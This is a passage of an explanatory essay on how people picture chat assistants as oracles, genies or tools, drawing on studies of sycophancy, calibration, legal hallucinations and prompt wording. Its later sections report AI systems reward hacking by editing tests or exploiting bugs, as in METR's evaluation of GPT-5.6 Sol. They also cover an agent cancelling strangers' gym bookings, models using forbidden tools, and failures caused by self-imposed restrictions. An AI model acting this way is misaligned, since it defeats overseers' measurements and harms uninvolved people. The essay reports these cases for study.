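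There is no single hallucination rate to look up, partly because researchers disagree about what to count and partly because the rate depends heavily on the question. For specialised legal research products that retrieve documents before answering, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites rates of 17% to 33% from a 2025 article. Newer versions may do better, but these products were made for professionals and had real law to search, so the figures are a reason not to assume that retrieval solves the problem.

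### Who is asking, and how

Unlike a printed encyclopedia, a chat assistant can give different people different answers, because its answer depends on everything in its context window, including what the user has let slip about herself and what she hopes to hear. If two flatmates quarrel over the heating bill and each describes the quarrel to a chatbot in her own words, it may tell each of them that she is being reasonable.

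Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person asking. Adapting to the user is often helpful, since a child and a chemist need different explanations of what an acid is. Adapting becomes a problem when the model changes its conclusion as well as its explanation.

In a 2026 trial, 1,015 people chosen to resemble the US population talked regularly for three weeks with one of three chatbots. One affirmed what they said, one contradicted them and one did neither. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), written partly by people who had worked on the trial, explains that the researchers produced these differences by prompting. A few lines of instructions that users never see can therefore determine whether a chatbot agrees or disagrees with them. Participants who talked with the affirming chatbot felt most understood. This is a problem for anyone who treats a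 chatbot as an oracle, because it is easy to mistake feeling understood for getting a good answer.

Cheng and colleagues also cite earlier findings that sycophantic replies made people more certain and more extreme in their attitudes without their noticing, and that people who had discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model were less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. One of the flatmates could test for sycophancy by describing the quarrel from the other's side in a new chat, with stored memory switched off, and checking whether the model sides with whoever is telling the story.

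### Confidence

Human experts often hesitate near the limits of their knowledge, and listeners take the hesitation as a warning. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers can get a similar warning from a chatbot's prose.

For each question, the researchers first recorded the model's confidence. On multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. On trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Users do not normally see either number. The model then explained its answer, and participants read the explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and its 301 participants judged 40 questions each.

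Participants consistently overestimated how accurate the answers were. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. As a result, the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and people used to easier questions would expect higher accuracy.

The choice of questions does less to explain why participants struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of answers, one correct and one incorrect, someone who cannot tell them apart will rate the correct one higher about half the time. The models' own confidence was higher for the correct answer about 75% to 78% of the time, but participants rated it higher only 59% to 60% of the time. The models' probabilities helped show which answers to doubt, but most of that information was lost when the models put their answers into prose. Participants who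 considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. Participants trusted long ones more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them spot errors. The opening words also had a strong effect, with "I am not sure" lowering trust and "I am sure" raising it. The researchers then simulated wording that matched the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. Participants were considerably better at judging whether these answers were correct. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could tell which of the model's answers were doubtful but did not know the right ones, which they could have looked up outside an experiment.

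The study suggests two causes of the overconfident prose but tests neither. The first is that developers reward responses that people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The second is that a model generates its explanation after its answer, so the explanation may simply be the text most likely to follow that answer, whether the answer is right or wrong.

These models are now old, but the problem persists. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study (the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data), finds that commercial models' confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. The models are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Asking a chatbot how sure it is may therefore help least on hard questions, where the user most needs a warning. Models' self-reports are unreliable in other ways too.

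### Questions without a factual answer

Cheng and colleagues use "LLM-as-oracle" to describe people turning to a language model as an authority on subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a partner or a job. This habit is narrower than trusting a chatbot's facts, and such questions have no correct answer for a model to find. Their definition depends on how someone phrases the request. For each of four kinds of task, they contrast a role in which the model supplies the judgement with one in which it helps the user reach their own. The invented examples below concern a friend who has cancelled dinner.

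| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Interpreter: "Is she annoyed with me?" | Contextualizer: "What reasons might she have had?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Was that rude of her?" | Deliberator: "How might each of us see it?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I invite her again?" | Strategist: "What could I do next?" |
| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write her a reply." | Editor: "Make my reply warmer." |

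The researchers had a language model sort real messages into these roles. Two human annotators agreed with the model about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers applied it to two public collections, WildChat and ThoughtTrace, and to chat histories that 52 people donated to them. The WildChat sample had about 60,000 prompts from 2023 and 2024, after a filter removed purely factual and creative requests. The ThoughtTrace sample had 8,526 prompts and responses from 2026, and the donated histories contained 140,834 messages going back as far as December 2022.

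In both public collections, more than 90% of the requests to understand people or judge right and wrong took the oracle form. Requests about what to do or write were split about evenly. Among the donors, the share of oracle requests rose steadily over almost four years, most clearly for the interpreter and decision-maker roles. WildChat showed weaker trends in the same direction. People may have become more willing to hand over their judgement, but the models and the people using them also changed over this period, and the data cannot fully separate these causes.

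Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role they used most. As a group, they ranked decision-maker fourth, though it was the most common. After seeing a report on their own messages, 19 said they wanted to rely less on AI as an oracle. The researchers did not check whether they did.

Cheng and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 520 participants to find out whether people treat an AI differently from a person. Each participant chose a real decision about work or relationships that they were unsure of and discussed it for six to eight turns. Some knew they were talking to an AI. Others thought they were talking to another participant, but it was really a language model playing a human, with artificial delays to make this believable. In both groups, each participant talked to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

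Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. About 65% of the people talking to the AI made at least one, compared with 51% of those talking to the supposed human. Most of the difference came from people asking for a decision. People may expect an AI to give answers and a stranger to chat. A model also writes differently when it acts as an assistant than when it plays a human, and the assistant's style may have prompted more of these requests. The experiment does not show how much each contributed.

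Before the conversation, people in the AI group also gave a metaphor for AI. Those with warmer metaphors were more likely to make oracle requests. An increase of one standard deviation in warmth was associated with 55% higher odds of making at least one, roughly the difference between a 65% chance and a 75% chance. More positive metaphors had a smaller association, with 34% higher odds. Oddly, people make more oracle requests to a machine than to a person, but also make more when they see the machine as warm. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people now see AI as both competent and warm, and that this combination makes them willing to hand over personal decisions. This is a reasonable guess, but the study did not assign metaphors at random, so people who already enjoyed asking AI for advice may have described it more warmly.

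The three-week trial gives some evidence that the model's behaviour matters too. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot and 5.5% of messages to the contradicting one, compared with 4.4% for the balanced one. Flattery alone cannot explain this, since contradiction had the same effect. Unlike the balanced chatbot, both took sides. The paper also reports that oracle requests rose significantly over the three weeks with the affirming chatbot but not with the balanced one. However, the balanced group's requests also tended upwards, and finding a significant trend in only one group does not show that the two trends differ.

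Cheng and colleagues then tried to make models respond less like oracles. One method was to add a line about the user's goal to the prompt. The models gave fewer verdicts when told that the user wanted to work the matter out for herself, and more when told that she wanted a fast answer. Telling them that she wanted to learn helped slightly. When the models chose the goal themselves, the large commercial ones chose "fast answer" 49% to 58% of the time, while small models with public weights did so at most 8% of the time. The other method was to train models further on pairs of responses in which the preferred response left the judgement to the user. This worked about as well as the prompts, though the researchers could try it only on the small models.

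Both methods have drawbacks. The models that had changed most scored lowest on an automated measure of response quality. The 200 people who compared the responses preferred the original verdicts, but chose the less oracle-like responses when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. A company that trains a model on immediate preferences will therefore tend to produce an oracle, even if many of its users would choose something else on reflection.

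The study measures how people ask and does not show that asking this way harms them. Under its definition, "Write her a reply saying I can't come" is oracle use, and most people could delegate that without losing much. Asking whether to leave a partner is riskier, because the answer depends on values and memories that the user has only partly described, and the model can still give a verdict without the rest.

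### Invented court cases

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the Manhattan judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Ibrahim and colleagues count six invented citations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The penalty was for more than a failure to check, because Castel found that the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and misled the court.

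Legal citations are close to a worst case for the oracle model. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris who tracks these cases, points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that citations always have the same format, so a model can easily fill in the template. Kalai's theory helps explain why the model can still get the content wrong. The format appears in thousands of texts, while a particular court's decision on a particular point may appear once or not at all. The resulting citation looks right in every detail but may refer to no real case. A lawyer who asks for a case supporting her argument has also assumed that one exists.

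Such filings are now common. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that Charlotin's public database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. Cases involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine and a half months of 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain.

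These numbers are easy to misread. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and filings that lawyers prepared correctly with AI, so the count could rise while the error rate falls. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Growth in new cases may also have stopped. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

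Some lawyers kept trusting chatbots after they had reason to doubt them. In a 2026 Louisiana case, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft a lawyer had written with the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. In New York, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), another lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. His client lost by default judgment, and the court later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Both lawyers relied on a chatbot to catch a chatbot's errors, which helps only if the second answer is more reliable than the first.

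General warnings do not seem to be enough. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois law firm partner with eleven years' experience who said she knew AI could hallucinate but did not understand that it could invent case law. She had an obvious interest in claiming this, particularly as another court had already sanctioned her for fake citations and she had published on the dangers of using AI without checking it. If she was sincere, she knew about hallucination in general but still expected the citations AI gave her to be real.

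The court records do not prove that a mistaken mental model caused these errors. Charlotin's data also point to time pressure, and a lawyer who knows that a citation may be false can still skip the check when rushed. Teaching people how a model generates text might help those who believe that it looks cases up, but it will do little for those who already know the risk and are in a hurry.

### Where the oracle model works

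For many everyday questions, treating a chatbot as an oracle does little harm. Kalai's argument about rare facts also implies that a model is much more likely to be right about facts that appear in thousands of texts, such as the boiling point of water or the plot of *Hamlet*. Other answers are easy to recognise. Someone who has forgotten the word for a person who studies insects will know that "entomologist" is right when the chatbot gives it. A wrong answer also matters less in a pub argument than in a decision about which medicine to take.

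An oracle can help with a personal decision if the user doesn't simply obey it. Cheng and colleagues cite research on coin flips in which people's feelings about the result reflected their existing preferences. A chatbot's answer could reveal a preference in the same way if a user reads "take the job" and feels disappointed. But unlike a coin, a chatbot also gives several paragraphs of persuasive reasons, which may lead her to dismiss that reaction.

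Users have better reason to rely on answers with sources they can open, because they no longer have to take the answers on trust. But they still have to read the sources. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors from legal cases. In 53% the cited case did not exist, in 26% the case was real but the filing misdescribed it, and in 20% the filing attributed false quotations to a judge. A lawyer who only confirms that each case exists would catch about half of these errors. She also has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim.

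Products that supply links make it quicker to check sources, but users still have to check them. Vaquill describes a 2026 appeal involving a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, an AI product sold to lawyers. The court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. Reading the sources also can't show what the answer left out. A lawyer may read five cited cases, confirm that they are real and that the chatbot described them accurately, and still lose because a sixth case overruled them.

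## Treating the system as a genie

People tend to treat a chat assistant as an oracle when they want an answer, but they are more likely to treat it as a genie when they want a letter, a spreadsheet or a working program. In Bostrom's scheme, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. Genies in folklore can also grant any wish, and they grant exactly what the words say.

A user can believe that an assistant is powerful without believing that it takes requests literally, and the reverse. A manager who types "sort out the budget" and goes to lunch is relying on the system's power and is likely to check too little. A programmer who rewrites a one-line request six times to close every loophole is worried that the system will take her literally, and she is likely to spend her effort in the wrong place.

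### The belief that it can do anything

A word processor's menus show what it can do, but a chat assistant has an empty box that accepts any request, so nothing on the screen shows where its abilities end. Someone who has just received a wedding speech, a tax formula and a passable sonnet from it has some reason to expect that it can handle the next request too.

Agents can strengthen this impression. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes how the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. When he came back, it had opened browsers, written its own screenshot tools, started a local web server to take measurements, and found the bug.

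*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) offers some evidence about who finds AI magical. Its seven studies mostly found that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were more willing to use AI. Most people expect the reverse. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

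| Study | Sample | Measure of willingness to use AI | Change in willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Share of people agreeing with four favourable statements | About −6 percentage points for each doubling of a country's AI skills score |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Use of a chatbot for four writing assignments (1–5) | −0.05 per correct answer |
| 3 | 401 online participants | Use of five kinds of AI product in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 per correct answer |
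| 4 | 1,006 American adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 per correct answer |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the statements from Study 1 (1–7) | −0.04 per correct answer |
| 6 | 1,099 online participants | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 per correct answer |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks (1–7) | −0.12 per correct answer for tasks thought to need human traits, +0.08 for the others |

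The differences are modest. The knowledge tests had 17 or 25 questions, and in Study 4 someone with ten more correct answers would score about one point lower on the seven-point scale. In Study 5, that person would score less than half a point lower.

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to perceived magic. They suggest that a person who doesn't know how a program can predict whether a joke is funny may suppose that it has a sense of humour, which seems magical and inspires awe. They would expect someone who knows about pattern matching to be less impressed. To test this, they asked participants in Study 4 how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry." In Study 5, they also asked about awe.

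The researchers then ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between knowledge and willingness was explained by perceived magic. They estimated how much the magic rating falls with each extra correct answer and how much willingness rises with the magic rating among people with equal knowledge, then multiplied the two. In Study 4, the result was between 0.01 and 0.03 points out of a total of 0.10, so perceived magic accounted for perhaps a fifth of the link. In Study 5, the path through magic and then awe was about as large as the whole link.

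A mediation analysis shows that the data fit one causal explanation, but others can fit equally well. People may describe AI as magical because they already enjoy using it. Some third trait, such as a taste for novelty, could raise both ratings. To test the causal explanation, researchers would have to teach a random half of the participants how AI works and see whether they became less willing to use it. Tully and colleagues did not do this, but they call for research on whether teaching people about AI has this effect.

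Study 7 is the strongest of the seven because the researchers assigned the tasks at random. One group rated tasks that seem to need human traits, such as writing an opinionated editorial. The other rated tasks from the same fields that don't seem to need them, such as checking a news outlet's sources. In the first group, people who knew less about AI were again more willing to hand the work over, but in the second, people who knew more were more willing. The magic account predicts this reversal because source-checking doesn't seem magical and knowledgeable people tend to rate AI as more capable.

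But careless answering could produce a similar reversal. Participants who click without much thought would do badly on the test and rate AI similarly for both kinds of task, while careful participants would score well and rate it low for editorials and high for source-checking. Everyone in the sample had passed two attention checks, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

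In Study 5, participants who knew less about AI found it more magical and feared it more, but rated it as less capable. Finding AI magical therefore seems closer to feeling wonder than to believing its power is unlimited. The studies help explain why the genie picture is attractive, but they don't show that people who hold it overestimate what the system can do.

People who expect a genie's unlimited power from an AI system will be disappointed fairly often. *OptionWorld* (2026) tested six systems as long-term personal assistants and recorded 2,096 failures, of which 160 were caused only by normal constraints such as quotas and permissions. In 30.2% of the remaining failures, the system had not gathered or combined the information it needed. In 21.3% it failed to take or adjust an available action, and in 18.9% it was held back by a restriction it had imposed on itself.

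### The belief that it does exactly what the words say

The fear of literal wishes has a longer history in writing about AI. Its best-known statement is by Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), who imagines a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user sets the probability of a reset for each outcome. If an outcome has a natural probability p and a reset probability r, its final probability is proportional to

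p × (1 − r).

If the reset probability is 99% when a fair coin lands heads and 1% when it lands tails, the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair outside. The device doesn't understand English, so you show it a photograph of her and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

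An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the natural chance that a firefighter carries her 20 metres to the pavement is 1 in 100, with a reset probability of 0.9999. The natural chance that an explosion throws her 200 metres is 1 in 10,000, but because the distance is greater, the reset probability is 0.9. Multiplying each natural chance by the chance of no reset gives 0.000001 for the firefighter and 0.00001 for the explosion. The resets therefore make the explosion ten times more likely than the rescue, although it was naturally 100 times less likely.

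If you change the wish to rule out explosions, she could fall from a window and break her neck. You could rule out falls too, but you also care about burns, trauma, the firefighter's life and, to a lesser extent, the dog. People leave such things out because they would never consider a plan that ignored them. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

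In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considers a system that optimises a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. Such a system will often push the other variables to extreme values. For example, a driving program that has to minimise only travel time will drive as fast as the car can go, because extra speed saves time and the objective doesn't include the passengers' comfort. Russell compares this to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and didn't exclude his food or his daughter.

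Both arguments are sound for a machine that maximises a stated quantity and gives no weight to anything else. In a note added to his essay in 2024, Yudkowsky explains that his point was about how much information it takes to specify human values, and therefore about what goals a powerful system would need. He rejects the reading, often given to these arguments, that an AI could not understand what people want. A system might correctly predict that you would hate the explosion and still cause it.

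A user's message to a chat assistant is a piece of text rather than a quantity to maximise. The model has learned to respond to such text from many examples of people making requests and other people understanding them. Developers have then rewarded the responses that people preferred. Few people who ask whether there is any water in the refrigerator would prefer to hear that there is some in the cells of the eggplant, the overly literal answer in an old joke that Schneier and Raghavan quote.

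### "Shorten this letter"

Suppose a tenant has written this to her landlord:

> The boiler has been broken since 3 November. I have rung you four times and nobody has called back. My baby is six weeks old. Please repair it by Friday or I will complain to the council.

A tenant pastes a letter about her boiler into a chat assistant with the instruction "Shorten this letter." A literal genie could delete everything after the words "The boiler", or return a blank page, because the instruction doesn't require the letter to still work. If the tenant expects the assistant to behave this way, she will add conditions such as "keep it in full sentences" and "don't remove the main point".

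The assistant will almost certainly keep to full sentences without being told. It is more likely to return something like this invented version:

> I'm writing about the boiler, which has been out of order for some time. I would be grateful if you could arrange a repair soon.

The letter has gone from 37 words to 25 and reads smoothly, but it has lost the date, the four calls, the baby, the deadline and the threat. The assistant guessed that the tenant wanted to sound polite, which her request didn't specify. If she was watching for a literal-minded genie, she may find the letter sensible, feel relieved and send it.

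Studies of editing have found changes of this kind. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared how people and language models revised essays about self-driving cars. Human edits typically changed the amount of language in each emotional category by less than 5%. The models increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%. In one example, the model removed the drawbacks of self-driving cars. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) also observe in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* that models tend to scatter their edits and noticeably change the meaning, while human editors make self-contained changes that preserve it.

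Language models don't always follow even precise instructions literally. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors in India used a language model to revise answers to patients' questions. The paper reports five instances in which the model did not carry out an editing instruction exactly as the doctor intended. One doctor had to repeat a request to remove the second and fourth sentences before the model got it right.

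The assistant could avoid many wrong guesses by asking the tenant what has to stay in. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) measured how often models ask clarifying questions. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from a public dataset, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The models answered directly more than 95% of the time in most conditions. The models that asked most often, from the Claude family, did so in at most about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions. All ten models are now old, so current rates may differ.

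When Su and Cardie asked the same models whether each question was ambiguous, most correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. They conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. That is partly right, but most of the models also flagged many clear questions, so some of this apparent recognition is just a tendency to say "ambiguous" when someone raises the possibility. Either way, the assistant is unlikely to ask the tenant about her letter unless she invites it to, for example by adding "ask me first if anything is unclear".

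Training partly explains why assistants often don't ask for clarification. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that developers train models mainly to answer questions, not to judge when they need more information. But people don't always ask either. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people working together on a block task often left ambiguities unresolved because resolving them would not have helped, and a language model sometimes asked when the person had not. Guessing is usually efficient, but it causes trouble when the guess matters and the user cannot see that the assistant has made one.

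### The search for magic words

A genie is bound by the words of a wish, so treating the system as one implies that there is a right wording. Many users collect phrases that are supposed to improve results, such as offering the model a tip, threatening it, or telling it that it is a world-class expert.

Chance alone can make such phrases seem to work. Suppose a plain request produces a good letter half the time. A user gets a bad one, adds "take a deep breath" and tries again. Because the software samples a new response each time, half of the users who do this will get a good letter even if the phrase does nothing, and they are the ones most likely to recommend the phrase.

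Wording matters, but the best evidence here concerns the information in a prompt. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that stated some requirements and left out others, then checked whether the output met each one. They did not test the effect of politeness, threats or offers of a tip.

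Leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Models were much better at guessing requirements about format, such as starting with a summary (70.7%), than requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather (22.9%). A user can therefore leave out "write clearly" and instead state the requirements specific to her case. The tenant might write, "Keep the date, the number of calls and the Friday deadline."

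These guesses are also unstable. When a prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, the later of two 2024 versions of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the earlier one to produce it. A prompt that seems perfectly worded may rely on a default that the next update removes.

Someone afraid of loopholes might try to state every requirement. Yang and colleagues also tested this, and found that performance could fall by 19% as the number of requirements in a prompt grew. The models could not follow so many instructions at once, and some requirements conflicted. Selecting which requirements to state worked better than stating them all, and made the prompts 43% shorter.

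Most users leave out information the system needs. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which people who had to convey a complete set of instructions through a chat window did so only 34% of the time. Adding a missing fact will probably help most people more than finding a better phrase.

### In training, the developer makes the wish

The genie model is much more accurate as a picture of training. During the part of post-training that uses rewards, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward is the kind of stated quantity that Yudkowsky and Russell had in mind, and the developer who designed it is the person making the wish. The AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2017) adapted the moral of the Midas story to "Be careful what you reward!"

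Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Suppose a developer wants a model to fix faulty programs. Each program comes with tests, which are short checks that it gives the right output for certain inputs. The request is "make the tests pass", and the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The model can earn the reward by repairing the program, but it may also be able to earn it by changing the tests or by making the program give the right outputs only for the tested inputs.

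Honest repairs and successful cheats earn the same reward, so training strengthens whichever behaviour succeeds. Suppose that on easy problems the model makes an honest repair in 60% of attempts and cheats successfully in 2%. Nearly all the rewarded attempts are then honest, and training mostly teaches repair. If on hard problems honest repairs succeed in 1% of attempts and cheating in 5%, five out of six rewarded attempts are cheats. A developer who gives the model harder problems to make it more capable may therefore also teach it to cheat, unless the scoring detects the cheating.

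Reward hacking can make a model's capability hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task did not allow. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

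| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

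The result shows how often METR caught a model cheating on difficult tests, and the rate on a user's ordinary work may be quite different. But habits formed in training can carry over into the finished product. The programmer Kent Beck, in *Genie Tarpit*, calls his coding assistants "genies". Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, warn that a coding agent told to make software pass its tests might edit the tests instead. They also mention an agent that got someone into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's reservations.

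Schneier and Raghavan propose a "genie coefficient" to measure the gap between what users mean and what agents do. They distinguish agents that misread a request from agents that carry it out correctly but cause harm elsewhere. The proposal has no results yet, and EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) objects that researchers have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. The distinction is still useful. The gym agent understood what "book me a class" meant. The other members' reservations were left out of the request, like the variables missing from Russell's objective, so interpreting "book" more carefully would not have protected them.

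The same applies to a programmer who asks an agent to make the tests pass. She can improve the request by saying that the program must work for all inputs, that the tests are off limits, and that she would rather hear about a failure than get a false success. METR believes the wording of a task can affect how often models cheat, so this is probably worth doing. It isn't guaranteed to work, since Schneier and Raghavan cite research in which models under pressure used tools their instructions had ruled out. She should also check whether the test files have changed and run the program on an input the tests don't cover.

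## Treating the system as a tool, an autocomplete or a library

When a programmer takes a program that her coding agent repaired and runs it on an input the tests don't cover, she is treating the agent as a tool. She checks what it produced and doesn't need to know why it might have cheated. If she releases a faulty program, she expects to take the blame.

This is a looser idea than Karnofsky's tool, which was a claim about how a program works internally. It requires only that people stay responsible and don't guess at the system's motives, and courts have tended to agree with it. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the court penalized the lawyers who had used ChatGPT.

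People who call a chatbot a tool, "autocomplete" or "a kind of library" all deny that it has a mind or aims of its own. But comparisons to a hammer, an autocomplete and a library each suggest different things to ask for and to check.

### Readings and testimony

A woman can find out that it is three degrees outside by reading a thermometer or by asking her neighbour. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge instrumental and the second testimonial, and Ernest Sosa compared the two in a 2006 essay. Both depend on the source being reliable. She can ask her neighbour how he knows, and blame him if he made it up, but with the thermometer she has to find out whether it is accurate and whether the temperature is within its range.

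A chatbot's reply looks like testimony because it is a sentence addressed to the user, often in the first person. That may lead the user to check the wrong thing. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, a survey of ways to think about LLMs, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) describes work by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people are fairly good at spotting flaws in what others tell them. That ability developed for judging speakers with intentions. A language model has no intention to deceive, and its wrong guesses can sound more plausible than the truth, because the truth is often odd. Two scholars whom Farrell quotes suggest that, as models contribute more text, people's intuitions about what is true will gradually become less accurate.

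This is a hypothesis, and Mercier and two colleagues are more optimistic about people's resistance to AI misinformation. But it fits the case of the student with the invented Balzac quotation. She could have asked whether the chatbot had any reason to lie, correctly decided that it didn't, and still handed in a false quotation.

Treating the reply as a reading avoids that mistake, but then she needs to know what the instrument measures. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, the philosopher Quentin Ruyant compares language models to maps and scientific models, which people use to draw conclusions about something else. Ruyant distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. An inaccurate map of Lisbon misrepresents the city, while someone who uses an accurate map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing it.

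Ruyant concludes that an LLM represents a class of appropriate texts and doesn't directly represent the world. Its makers define that class through their choice of data and rewards. On this view the Balzac line could be a good reading, since it is the sort of sentence that belongs in such a reply. The student misused the model by taking the line as evidence about a novel.

A critic could use Ruyant's theory to argue against this conclusion. Ruyant favours the view that norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents, and he allows that established practice can set these norms. Searching for information is already the most common use of chatbots among American adults. If that practice sets the norm, the student used the product as intended and the product failed.

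### How an LLM performs as an instrument

A trustworthy instrument gives stable readings, makes its failures visible and does nothing its user didn't ask for. Bathroom scales normally do all three.

An LLM's answers to the same question can vary because the software samples them. Many good instruments are noisy too, and the usual remedy is to repeat the measurement. Repeating a question to an LLM reduces the noise from sampling, but if the model has learned to favour the wrong answer, repetition makes that error more consistent. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a user takes the majority answer from nine separate chats. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the probability is only 0.4, the majority will be right about 27% of the time, which is worse than asking once.

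If scales always read two kilos too high, their owner can discover the fault with a known weight. No single test can do the same for a chatbot, because correct answers about French rivers are little evidence that it will be right about obscure court cases. Its answers also depend on how a question is worded. In *AI as social technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) warn that if organisations use LLMs to interpret their general goals, small differences in prompts could give staff radically different answers.

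Failures are even harder to see. In his blog post *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains that a language model treats different-looking contexts as similar, which lets it respond to prompts that never appeared in its training text. Where a statistics program might return "NA", its code for a missing value, the model returns sensible-looking text. This usually helps the user, but it also makes it hard to tell when the model has gone wrong.

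Failures are also more likely in rare situations. Farrell and Shalizi point out that training a statistical model for good average performance means accepting worse results there in return for better ones in common situations. A question about an unusual illness or a small minority's customs may therefore get a poor answer with no sign that it is less reliable than usual. The model's internal probabilities contain some information about reliability, as the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues found, but most of it is lost in the prose.

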